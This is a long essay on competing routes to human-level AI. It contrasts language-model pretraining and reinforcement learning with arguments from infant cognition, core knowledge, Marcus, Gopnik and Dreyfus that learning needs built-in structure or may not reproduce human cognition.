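The leading laboratories started instead with what adults have written down, partly because they had tried the alternative and failed. Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, remembers when much of the field used reinforcement learning to teach programs to play games. He doubted that games would ever lead to a program that could do work like an accountant's, so he worked on Universe, a project in which a program operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the project was far too early. A program that types and clicks at random almost never does anything worth rewarding, so it uses vast computing power and learns nothing.

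Developers now train programs to operate computers, but they start with a language model, which has already learned from text what a web page is and what people do with one. "You have to get the language model first," Karpathy said. Dupoux and colleagues face much the same start-up problem with their artificial child, and would solve it with millions of simulated lives. The laboratories had an easier solution, which was to train on text that already existed.

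### How developers make a language model

Developers begin by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to make this average as small as possible:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here T is the number of tokens, x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability the network assigned to that token based on the tokens before it. A token assigned a probability of one half adds one bit to the sum, and one assigned a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds ten bits. This stage, called pretraining, uses most of the text. Meta trained Llama 3, for example, on about 15 trillion tokens.

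Patel calculated that the weights of a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 could hold only about 0.07 bits per training token. Karpathy compares the knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago. The model's current input works more like working memory. The network keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each input token, roughly 35 million times as much, which is why a model answers questions about a chapter far better when the chapter is in its input. Pretraining also produces in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a description or a few examples in the input, with no change to the weights. Karpathy thinks this ability arises because the internet contains so many patterns that a good predictor has to learn to continue.

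A pretrained model continues text, which isn't the same as being helpful. Given a question, it may produce five more, as if continuing a page of exam questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. People once wrote most of these examples, but other models now produce many of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers made such examples to teach a model to work with long documents. They collected tasks with inputs of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens and had an existing model attempt each one several times. They graded the attempts against a reference answer if there was one. Otherwise, a judge graded them for correctness, completeness and whether they kept to the documents. The developers also removed examples in which a model had guessed at something it couldn't know, so that the new model wouldn't learn to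 guess.

Next comes reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or run a piece of code to see whether it passes its tests. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a model from the chip company NVIDIA, lists tasks in mathematics, science, software engineering, office work, web search and much else, with sixteen attempts at each. The training largely follows a method known as GRPO, which in its standard form scores each attempt against the others at the same task:

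$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Attempt i is scored as (r_i − r̄)/s, where r_i is its reward, r̄ is the average reward, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If a correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and four of the sixteen attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the task. This happened with Universe, whereas a model that has read many proofs will get some proofs right on the first try.

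Finally, developers teach the model to use tools over long stretches of work. The model writes a command, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input before it chooses its next step. Skill at reasoning doesn't automatically make a model good at this. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that had practised hard problems but had seen no examples of tool use. After the same introductory training in agent work, it did much worse than a rival on most tests of such work. Adding tool-use examples to pretraining closed much of the gap. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found that models learned more from records of exchanges in which the model took more turns. In February 2026 Karpathy described a further layer, a new kind of program that runs on top of such agents and adds scheduling and "a kind of persistence" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

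Training on adult knowledge first nearly reverses the order in which children learn. The model trains on most of what adults have written about a subject before it first has to act and deal with the consequences.

### The Bitter Lesson

Supporters of this route have a historical argument as well as a practical one. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes it in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem, and by a large margin.

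A researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computing power over the few years of a typical project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know. This works and is satisfying. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and the built-in knowledge makes the program more complicated and harder to scale up. Eventually a simpler method running on a much bigger computer overtakes it.

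Sutton's cases fit this well. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Kasparov. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play as well as search. In the 1970s, speech recognition systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks made this unnecessary. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so designers should stop trying to build in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, and should build in only methods for discovering those contents.

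Six days later Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied that human ingenuity had only moved to a different part of the work. Image-recognition networks were the great success of the time, but people had designed their front end to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this from scratch would need vastly more resources. Networks also made mistakes when designers left knowledge out. One network for self-driving cars took a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake people don't make because they know that stop signs are red, even in odd light. An engineer could fix this with a huge set of labelled pictures, but Brooks saw that as another way of building the knowledge in. He wanted researchers to count everything a method uses, including data, electricity and people's work. A self-driving car's computers used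 about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain.

Brooks is right that the human work has moved elsewhere, with thousands of people now preparing data and designing training tasks. But this does little to weaken Sutton's claim about which methods win, and some of Brooks's criticism has aged badly. He complained that people had to design a particular network for each problem, whereas developers now use one design, the transformer, for text, sound and video. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks grants that language models worked far better than anyone expected, without any of the experience of the world that he and most other researchers had thought necessary. He still holds that people choose the inputs and outputs. For example, speech recognition systems learn from sound that engineers have already cut into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split into frequency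 bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a human listener needs.

Researchers at the big laboratories treat Sutton's essay as almost beyond question and language models as its best example, but Sutton disagrees about the models. In a second interview, with Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), he conceded that language models use massive computation, but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects programs that learn from their own experience to overtake them. There is a precedent in Go, where DeepMind's AlphaZero, which trained without human games, beat its predecessor AlphaGo, which had started from them.

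Sutton also thinks that imitation is the wrong foundation. A language model learns what a person would say next, not what will happen next. He argues that without a goal, nothing makes one reply better than another, so the model has no truth to correct itself against. This is a fair description of pretraining, but it is much less true of later stages, where a model can learn from whether the programs it writes pass their tests. Patel put this to him and suggested that pretraining gives a model enough knowledge to get some answers right, so that it can then learn from experience. In a later reply, Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Sutton's answer is that researchers could always have started from human knowledge and then scaled up, but that in practice they get attached to the knowledge and lose to methods that scale better.

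That generalisation about researchers may not hold this time. By 2026 his objection had become narrower. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls language models a positive example of the bitter lesson because they allowed learning on an enormous scale, and a negative one because the internet is finite. He sees no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at a new company, is happy for developers to do as much pretraining as they like. Both men object that the weights then stop changing, so conversations with millions of people have no lasting effect on the model. Javed doubts that anyone can fix this by adding continual learning to an existing model, and would train a new one with different algorithms. If he is right, laboratories can still train on adult knowledge first, but they will have to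 start over with new models.

### Language as the way in

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who ran a Google team that built next-word suggestions for phone keyboards, argues in *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera, 2025) that predicting text can require knowledge and reasoning. Some predictions are trivial, such as the word that follows "Humpty". But completing a sentence about the height of Mount Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies requires the height of the mountain, the thickness of a penny and some arithmetic. Another of his examples is about a woman whose dog has died and who hasn't left the house for days. Predicting what her friends decide to do requires inferring what they think she is feeling.

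Anyone can turn a written exam, whether in law, medicine or programming, into a set of such blanks. So filling in blanks, which looks like a narrow task, includes every task that people can do at a keyboard. Agüera y Arcas calls the restriction to a keyboard "an enormous caveat", since it rules out walking the dog and folding the laundry, but the remaining tasks include any job that people could do from home during the pandemic.

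The argument shows that a perfect predictor would need all these abilities, but not that training will produce one. Most blanks in ordinary text are easy, so a model could score well on average while failing the hard ones. Agüera y Arcas admits that almost nobody in the field, himself included, expected prediction alone to be enough. He changed his mind in 2021, when LaMDA, a large Google model, could hold an interesting conversation and pass a fair number of aptitude tests.

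Musser notes that some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Language is a separate faculty in humans, so human psychology gives little reason to expect that learning language will produce other mental abilities. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. They can also use other programs for tasks they do badly, such as long sums.

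In-context learning matters more to this case than any single test. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task that someone can describe. For example, a language model can at least attempt a game from a description, even if the game was invented after the model was trained, whereas a chess program can't use a description of draughts.

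They extend the claim to the senses and the body. A transformer needs its input as a sequence of tokens, but the tokens don't have to stand for words. Developers can cut a picture into small squares and convert each one into the same kind of list of numbers that the network uses for a word. They can do something similar with sound and, in principle, with the readings from a robot's joints and the commands to its motors. On this view, perception and physical control are additional languages for a system that has already learned one. Training on text should then help with physical tasks, since a model trained on text about kettles can identify the handle as the part to hold.

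Converting pictures into tokens works, but a model that can process them is still far from controlling a body competently. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific review from February, reports that models that did well in complex settings still failed at counting objects and reasoning about physical space. The experiment with tool use also gives some reason for doubt, because the missing ability came more easily when the developers included examples from early on, even though it was much closer to text than grasping is. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves wrote in 2023 that manual labour remained a major challenge for the most sophisticated AI. Some developers had already connected models to robots by then, but connecting a model to a robot does not by itself give it physical skill.

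### What the route has produced

The most impressive results are in mathematics. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This result is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), a committee of outside experts, accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.

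On the same day, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, after one of its internal Claude models found the central algorithm without human input. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It did so by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, as GeekRadar (2026) explains in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

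These results count for more than test scores. Karpathy had lost faith in benchmarks by the end of 2025 because they consist of checkable tasks, and laboratories inevitably end up training on very similar ones (excerpted in hsu.cy, 2025). But nobody could have trained a model on the answer to a problem that no one had solved. The results are also evidence against the idea that a machine that starts by imitating people can never surpass them.

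The proofs don't show that the model could have produced them without people, and the Yang–Mills committee complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on. Mathematics also suits this method of training unusually well, because a program can check every step. When Patel brought up the medals that models had won at the mathematical olympiad, Sutton answered that working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. The proofs that followed are far harder than olympiad problems, but finding them is still a matter of working out the consequences of assumptions.

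Software can also be checked, though less completely. Models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing faults it had found. The properties were limited, such as the absence of a certain kind of crash for inputs up to a given size. Even so, people had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel.

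Results on more ordinary office work are more mixed. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how the company's own agents did on research tasks that its staff gave them. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that AI does nearly half of the research at OpenAI. But doubling in seven months is fast, and these tasks are the kind of work that the company's charter was meant to cover.

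### Ghosts rather than animals

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) defends this route but doesn't think it leads to anything like a person. He agrees with Sutton that animals don't learn by copying text or anything resembling it, and he identifies Sutton's ideal with Turing's child machine, but he doubts that the ideal describes animals either. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could not do if it had to start by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for rewards. Evolution has already supplied most of this ability, and much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing.

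Evolution gives animals a good starting point for learning, and a neural network with billions of weights needs one too. Researchers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain the network on text, and Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution". He doesn't think AlphaZero shows that a machine can do without it, because Go is a small closed world with perfect rules.

Patel found a flaw in the comparison between pretraining and evolution. A human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mostly pass on a way of learning, whereas pretraining passes on facts. Karpathy answered that pretraining does both, and that the facts may be a handicap, because models rely on them and do badly when a problem is unlike anything on the internet. He would like to find a way to remove most of the knowledge and keep what he calls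 the cognitive core, though no one has yet shown how. That would turn an adult-first system into something closer to a child, with the ability to learn and little else.

Karpathy says the result so far is more like a ghost than an animal, an imperfect replica distilled from human documents. In *The space of minds*, he traces the difference to what each had to be good at. An animal must keep its body alive among other animals, and failing at almost any task can kill it, so it can't have large gaps in its abilities. Developers select a language model first for imitating text, then for collecting rewards on particular tasks, and then for pleasing its users. Nothing in that process penalizes a model for failing at something no one thought to include, so it can prove a theorem and still miscount the letters in a word. Karpathy leaves open whether further training will make these systems more like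 animals, or whether they will stay as different from animals as aeroplanes are from birds and be just as useful.

Training on adult knowledge first suits the definitions of human-level AI that are based on work, as long as the work can be done at a keyboard. It offers much less for the manual jobs on Nilsson's list until the promised senses and hands arrive, and it doesn't attempt to produce Michie's human-type machine. Chollet's standard, which measures how much experience a system needs to gain a skill, is harder to apply. Fifteen trillion tokens is far more than a person could read in a lifetime. But if Karpathy is right that pretraining stands in for evolution, it should be compared with the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the zebra, and the model's own experience begins only when someone gives it a new task.

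## The case that learning needs built-in knowledge

A zebra foal can run soon after birth because evolution has built in most of what it needs to do so. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks human newborns have built-in knowledge too, and already see the world in terms of people, places and things. Because newborns can't even hold up their heads, it is easy to assume, as Turing did, that they start with very little in their minds. "Turing was brilliant, but he got this one wrong," Tenenbaum told a conference in 2018, according to TechTarget's *Machine intelligence could benefit from child's play*. He added that many AI researchers had got it wrong too.

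If Tenenbaum is right, a child machine would be much harder to write than Turing hoped. The objection also applies to the laboratories' approach, because a network that starts from random weights lacks whatever babies start with, whether it trains on text or video. Most of the evidence for built-in knowledge comes from how long babies look at things before they can talk.

### Rods, screens and boxes

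Babies who see the same thing repeatedly look at it for less and less time, but they look longer again when they see something that strikes them as different. Psychologists call the decline habituation and use it to find out which of two new displays a baby finds more different from the old one.

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, used this method to test whether four-month-olds see a partly hidden object as a single thing. Sixteen babies watched a rod slide from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Whenever a baby looked away for two seconds, a curtain closed and then reopened, and this was repeated until looking time had fallen by half. The experimenters then took the block away and alternately showed a whole rod and two short rods with a gap between them, all moving as before.

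The babies had seen only the two ends of the rod. They then looked about 32 seconds longer at two short rods than they had on the last habituation trial, and less than a second longer at a whole rod. If they had taken in only the ends, the two short rods should have looked familiar and the whole rod new. Another sixteen babies, who had first watched a display in which only the top of the rod moved, looked about equally at both.

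Movement was essential. When the rod stood still, babies gave no sign of seeing it as one object, even though its ends matched in colour and lined up. When a piece of rod and a polygon moved together behind the block, babies treated them as connected, despite their different shapes. Kellman and Spelke suggested that people may begin life with a notion of objects as things that hold together and move as a unit, and learn later that objects tend to have regular shapes and colours. Four-month-olds can do very little with their hands, which counts against Piaget's view that children construct the idea of an object by acting on things.

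These babies had already been awake for perhaps a thousand hours, so they could have learned this by watching. Elizabeth Spelke addresses this problem in *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), a summary of her later work. She reports that newborns also see the rod as whole, but only when it moves in rapid jumps, and that newly hatched chicks show similar abilities.

The other famous experiment concerns objects that disappear from view completely. Piaget had found that babies under about nine months don't lift a cloth to reach a toy underneath, and concluded that for them a hidden object no longer exists. But they may just be unable to perform two actions in sequence. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman devised a test that required babies only to look (*Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, 1985).

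Twenty-one babies watched a hinged screen swing back and forth through a half circle until they lost interest. The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hiding the box, stopped when it reached the box, and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen kept going until it lay flat, as if the box were gone, then swung back to reveal the box still there. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a change of lighting, which switched the babies' view to an identical stage without the box.

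The babies looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials, even though they already knew its full swing. If they cared only about how the screen moved, they should have looked longer at the possible event, whose shorter swing was new. Another 22 babies saw the box off to one side, out of the screen's path, and showed no overall preference. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden object still exists in the same place and that another solid object can't pass through it.

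### Does looking longer mean knowing?

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, offered a simpler explanation. Babies sometimes prefer a familiar sight until they have finished taking it in, so they may have looked at the full swing because they were still working on it. Bogartz and colleagues expressed looking time as a sum. L is the baby's general level of looking. C_S is the effect of a change in the screen's swing, which they add when the swing differs from the familiar one and subtract when it doesn't. C_B does the same for the presence of the box, and P for impossibility. For babies who got used to the full swing with no box, this gives:

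$$\text{impossible} - \text{possible} = (L - C_S + C_B + P) - (L + C_S + C_B - P) = 2P - 2C_S$$

A baby who finds the impossible event surprising has a positive P. But a baby who prefers the familiar swing has a negative C_S and will also look longer at the impossible event, even if P is zero, so the two test events can't distinguish between these explanations. Bogartz and colleagues therefore habituated each of 36 babies to one of three events, then tested each baby on four. Novelty and familiarity accounted for the looking times, and there was no sign that impossibility had an effect. In a second experiment, babies who had fewer trials to get used to a swing were more likely to prefer the familiar one.

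This is a serious objection, but it doesn't fit the original control group's results very well. Those babies had got used to the same full swing, so they should have preferred it too. They did, but only on the first pair of trials and only if they saw that swing first.

*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 experiments on 1,899 babies. On average, babies looked 2.1 seconds longer at an unexpected event than at an expected one. They also looked 1.7 seconds longer at an expected event that was visually new than at the last familiar one. Different factors affected the two responses, which suggests that surprise isn't only a response to visual novelty. Habituating babies, rather than showing them a fixed number of trials, increased the effect of visual novelty but didn't affect surprise. Surprise was weaker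 in older babies, while the effect of visual novelty didn't vary with age. The average effect of surprise is small, at 0.29 standard deviations, and may be an overestimate, because one of two statistical checks suggested that studies with weak results were missing.

Psychologists still disagree about what these results show about infants' knowledge. Paulus (2022) thinks the violation-of-expectation method depends on too many questionable assumptions and that the field should abandon it, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it. The best evidence for real expectations comes from experiments in which an explanation removes the surprise. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, describe an experiment in which a tall toy rabbit passes behind a screen with a window in its upper half but never appears in the window. Five-and-a-half-month-olds look longer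 at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. The difference disappears if they have first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen. A simple preference for novelty doesn't explain this change; presumably the infants realise that there could be two rabbits.

The same research also shows how much babies don't know. At three and a half months, they look longer when a tall object vanishes behind a short screen. They don't react to a tall object vanishing inside a short container until about seven and a half months, or inside a short tube until fourteen months. At seven and a half months, they are surprised when a box balances on a narrow support under its middle, though this is physically possible. Any knowledge babies start with is therefore incomplete, and they learn much of what they know about objects in the first year.

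### Core knowledge and start-up software

Spelke's explanation is that babies have a few basic systems, which she calls core knowledge, that guide what they learn. In *Core systems in human cognition*, Kinzler and Spelke (2007) listed four, for objects, agents, numbers and geometry, with a possible fifth. Spelke now counts six: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Each one deals with very general properties. The system for objects represents them as solid and moving along continuous paths, but contains nothing about cups or cars. The system for agents represents them as having goals and pursuing them efficiently. Spelke thinks that these systems work from birth, without our being aware of them, and that we share them with many other animals.

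Some of the clearest evidence that such abilities can exist without learning comes from animals, because experimenters can control everything the animals see. Eleanor Gibson built a "visual cliff", a platform between a shallow drop and a deep one. Invisible glass made both sides safe to walk on. Rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. Cats raised in the dark walked on both sides at first, but began to avoid the deep side as their vision improved, even though all their experience up to then had taught them that it was safe.

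In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman apply ideas like these to AI. They argue that a machine needs the "start-up software" of a young child, including intuitive physics (basic expectations about how objects behave) and intuitive psychology (an understanding that other people have goals and beliefs). Both make learning faster. For example, a child watching an expert play an unfamiliar video game assumes that the figure on the screen is trying to win rewards and avoid harm, and can then infer which objects are good and which are bad without touching them.

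Lake and colleagues also want machines to learn by building causal models. A program that recognises patterns can learn that two things tend to occur together, but a causal model represents what causes what. A machine can therefore use such a model to explain an event, work out what would have happened otherwise, and plan. The researchers also want machines to combine old concepts into new ones, and to learn new tasks faster by using what they learned on earlier ones.

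Their proposal requires only that this knowledge be in place before a person tries to learn something like a video game, whether evolution provided it or the baby learned it. They don't claim that all of it must be innate, which makes their proposal easier to defend than the claim that engineers have to write the start-up software by hand.

Tenenbaum's own approach borrows from video games. A game engine is the software that makes objects fall, bounce and collide, and he considers such engines a first approximation to the common sense built into young children's brains. A machine with such an engine could simulate a stack of blocks to see whether it will topple. But children also extend and correct their engines, so the machine would have to be "a program that learns programs". Tenenbaum calls this "the hard problem of learning". In 2018 his example of progress was a program that could see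 a single character from a new alphabet and work out how someone might have produced it.

### What to build in

The psychologist Gary Marcus has made the most detailed suggestions about what engineers should put in. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes cognition as a function of four variables:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing information, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have r and k at zero and a as small as possible, leaving nearly everything to e. Marcus points out that a can't be zero, because a learner with no assumptions has no reason to generalise from its examples one way rather than another. So even people who think nearly everything is learned accept some innate structure, and the argument is about how much.

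Marcus uses AlphaZero as his test case because DeepMind had presented its Go research as starting from a blank slate. But AlphaZero started with a lot of built-in knowledge. Its programmers gave it the rules of the game, the layout of the board and a method for searching possible moves. They also used convolutional layers, which let a network recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board. An earlier DeepMind program had learned Atari games from little more than the pixels, the score and the joystick controls. Marcus guesses that DeepMind tried that program on Go and that it failed.

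His list of ten things to build in, which Brooks reproduces, is mostly about representation. Several items are close to Spelke's core knowledge: representations of objects; a capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and individuals that persist over time; the principle that things move continuously through space and time; and causality. The list also includes a way to represent affordances (what one can do with an object, such as sit on it) and translational invariance, which convolutional layers provide.

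The more abstract items come from logic and language. Structured, algebraic representations let a mind distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", which contain the same words. Operations over variables let it apply a rule such as x + 0 = x to a number it has never seen. The type-token distinction is the difference between cups in general and one particular cup. The last item is a capacity to weigh costs against benefits.

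Brooks adds the example of colour constancy, which lets a two-year-old see a red ball as red in both sunlight and shade. He argues that this ability doesn't arise naturally from looking at images online. Mechanisms to correct for the light evolved because real objects don't change colour when the light does. Brooks thinks researchers would probably make faster progress if they built important modules like this in advance. He also asks enthusiasts for learning whether they would rather have their pay calculated by a spreadsheet or by a network that had studied millions of spreadsheets.

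### DARPA's artificial infants

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, backed these ideas in 2018 with a funding programme called Machine Common Sense. One part aimed to collect everyday knowledge by reading the web. The other aimed to match the abilities of a child of up to eighteen months, and took its three subjects (objects, agents and places) from developmental psychology. Its tests were modelled on experiments with infants. Some tests required a system to watch a simulated scene and judge whether what happened was plausible. Others required it to act, for example by finding and fetching an object in a simulated room.

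In work that the programme funded, Gala Stojnić, Moira Dillon and colleagues showed eleven-month-olds and neural networks the same kind of animation, in which simple shapes moved around and approached objects. The babies expected a shape to seek a particular object rather than a particular place, and to take an efficient route to it. The networks had trained on similar animations but failed to reproduce these expectations. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Tenenbaum and others achieved nearly perfect scores on most of the same tasks using a program with the built-in assumption that agents have goals and pursue them with some efficiency.

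This is about what Tenenbaum would have predicted, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. As Chollet warned, a developer can always raise a program's score by building in knowledge of the task. The networks were also tiny by today's standards. Margoni and colleagues describe the results of infant-style tests on AI systems up to 2024 as mixed.

### Learning what evolution supplies

Asked about the ten items in a 2017 debate with Marcus, Yann LeCun suggested that an AI system didn't need any of them to be innate. People who agree with him can still accept that babies start with knowledge of objects. They can say that this knowledge evolved through a kind of trial and error, and that a machine can acquire it the same way, for example through the outer loop that Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose for setting a learner's starting state.

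The line between innate and learned knowledge is not always clear. Spelke describes experiments on fetal mice whose retinas, before they have seen anything, produce activity patterns like those an animal sees as it moves forwards. She thinks this activity may produce or sharpen their innate perception of depth. If so, the brain trains itself before birth on data it generates, and engineers could copy this process without writing down any facts about depth.

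Patel's point about the size of the genome seems to support LeCun only in part, because core knowledge wouldn't need much space. A few gigabytes can't specify a brain connection by connection, which is a good argument against innate knowledge of something as specific as giraffes but a poor one against an innate expectation that objects are solid. The physics engine of a video game takes up a few megabytes, and Spelke's systems are more general and less precise than that.

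The history of AI is a bigger problem for Marcus. The Bitter Lesson lists cases where learning beat hand-built knowledge, and the same has since happened with some of his own examples. Marcus credited convolution with making deep learning work, but transformers, which don't have translational invariance built in, now match or beat convolutional networks at recognising images when given enough data. MuZero learned its own model of the games it played, although its search was still built in. Language models write working programs full of variables without having been given a module for variables. Models trained on video have also picked up some knowledge of objects. A language model can use a spreadsheet, Brooks's example, much as an accountant does.

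Marcus could rightly reply that the transformer is itself a well-chosen piece of innate structure designed by people, but it is very different from the structures on his list. Efficiency is a stronger argument for his side. A baby learns about objects within months from little experience, while the methods that replaced hand-built structure generally needed far more data. Innate knowledge may therefore matter much more for a machine that has to learn as quickly as a child than for one that can train on everything people have written.

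### Childhood as exploration

The psychologist Alison Gopnik puts more emphasis on how children use what they are born with. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* she points out that, across many species, a longer childhood goes with greater intelligence and flexibility in adults. She thinks this is because any learner has to divide its time between exploring new possibilities and exploiting what already works. An adult animal that explores too much may starve, but a child has adults to feed and protect it, so it can try things that are unlikely to work.

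Gopnik compares this to a "high-temperature" search, a computing term for one that makes large, varied jumps through the possible solutions. Programs often start this way and then "cool down", making smaller changes to the best solution found so far. A program that starts cool tends to stop at the first decent solution. On this view, an engineer who builds in an adult's priorities from the start may prevent the machine from finding better solutions, however good its innate knowledge is.

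In *Child's Play* (2015) she identifies two things that young children could do and computers couldn't. The first is choosing which of infinitely many hypotheses to test. Machines had become very good at testing a hypothesis against data, but choosing one is the hard part, and preschoolers are sometimes better at it than adults. The second is collecting their own data, which she calls "getting into everything". Machines at the time learned mainly from data that people had already selected.

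Exploration works badly without some idea of where to look, as Karpathy found when his programs clicked at random on web pages. Babies do better at this, and *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* (Perez and Feigenson, 2022) starts from the finding that they explore more after something surprises them. In a well-known 2015 experiment by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, eleven-month-olds who had seen a toy apparently pass through a wall tended to bang it on the table, while those who had seen it apparently float tended to drop it. The babies could hardly have chosen such suitable tests unless they already expected toys to be solid and to fall.

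## The case that machine learning cannot reproduce human cognition

Spelke, Marcus and Tenenbaum think that a learning machine needs to start with more than a network of random weights. Other critics think that something about human cognition makes it impossible for any machine that learns from data to reproduce it, whatever the machine starts with. If these critics are right, neither more computing power nor a better choice of what to build in will help.

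### Dreyfus on rules and skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began attacking AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and expanded his critique in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The programs of the time applied hand-written rules to hand-written facts. Dreyfus thought their programmers had inherited an old mistake from philosophy, the assumption that people do everything by following rules that could in principle all be written down.

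One of Dreyfus's examples was betting on a horse. A program can take account of the horse's age, its past results and its jockey. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and occasionally a fact like that decides the race. Nobody can list all such facts beforehand. A programmer could add a rule for picking out the relevant ones, but that rule would hold only in some circumstances, and the program would need a further rule to recognise those. Dreyfus thought people never enter this regress because they have bodies, need and want things, and are always in the middle of some situation, so a few things strike them as important and they never consider the rest.

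He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, found the same pattern in how people acquire skills. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named. Later the driver goes by the sound of the engine, and eventually changes gear without thinking. The brothers saw no reason to believe that the expert still follows the beginner's rules, only faster.

Dreyfus pointed out that strong chess players see at a glance which part of the board matters, while programs search through thousands of positions. People may well play this way, but it doesn't follow that a machine needs to. Deep Blue beat Kasparov even though it also relied on searching through positions.

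Dreyfus recognised early that neural networks don't contain the kind of rules he had attacked. In 1988 he and his brother wrote that networks might vindicate the philosophers who held that people can act intelligently without having a theory of the world. By 1992, when he reissued his book as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, his objection had shifted to how networks generalise. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and a network may settle on one that no person would. He told a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that learned to pick out photographs of forests with tanks hidden in them. It failed on new photographs because the original pictures with tanks had all been taken in different weather from the rest, and it had learned to recognise the weather. Dreyfus argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared our needs, desires and emotions, and had a body like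 ours that could move and get hurt. He didn't think that just having a body was enough, and in 2007 he complained that Brooks's robots reacted to fixed features of their surroundings and had no sense of how the importance of a thing changes with the situation.

The regress of rules is a good argument against hand-written programs, and their failure to capture common sense supports it. It doesn't apply to a trained network, because nobody has to give the network a complete list of relevant facts. The remaining claim, about bodies and needs, is a prediction about how networks will generalise, and it could be wrong. A language model has no body and no physical needs, but people who have both wrote its training text, and their needs affect what they mention. If someone tells a current model that the favourite is allergic to goldenrod and that the course is covered in it, the model will identify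 the problem, which Dreyfus gave no reason to expect of a system trained only on text.

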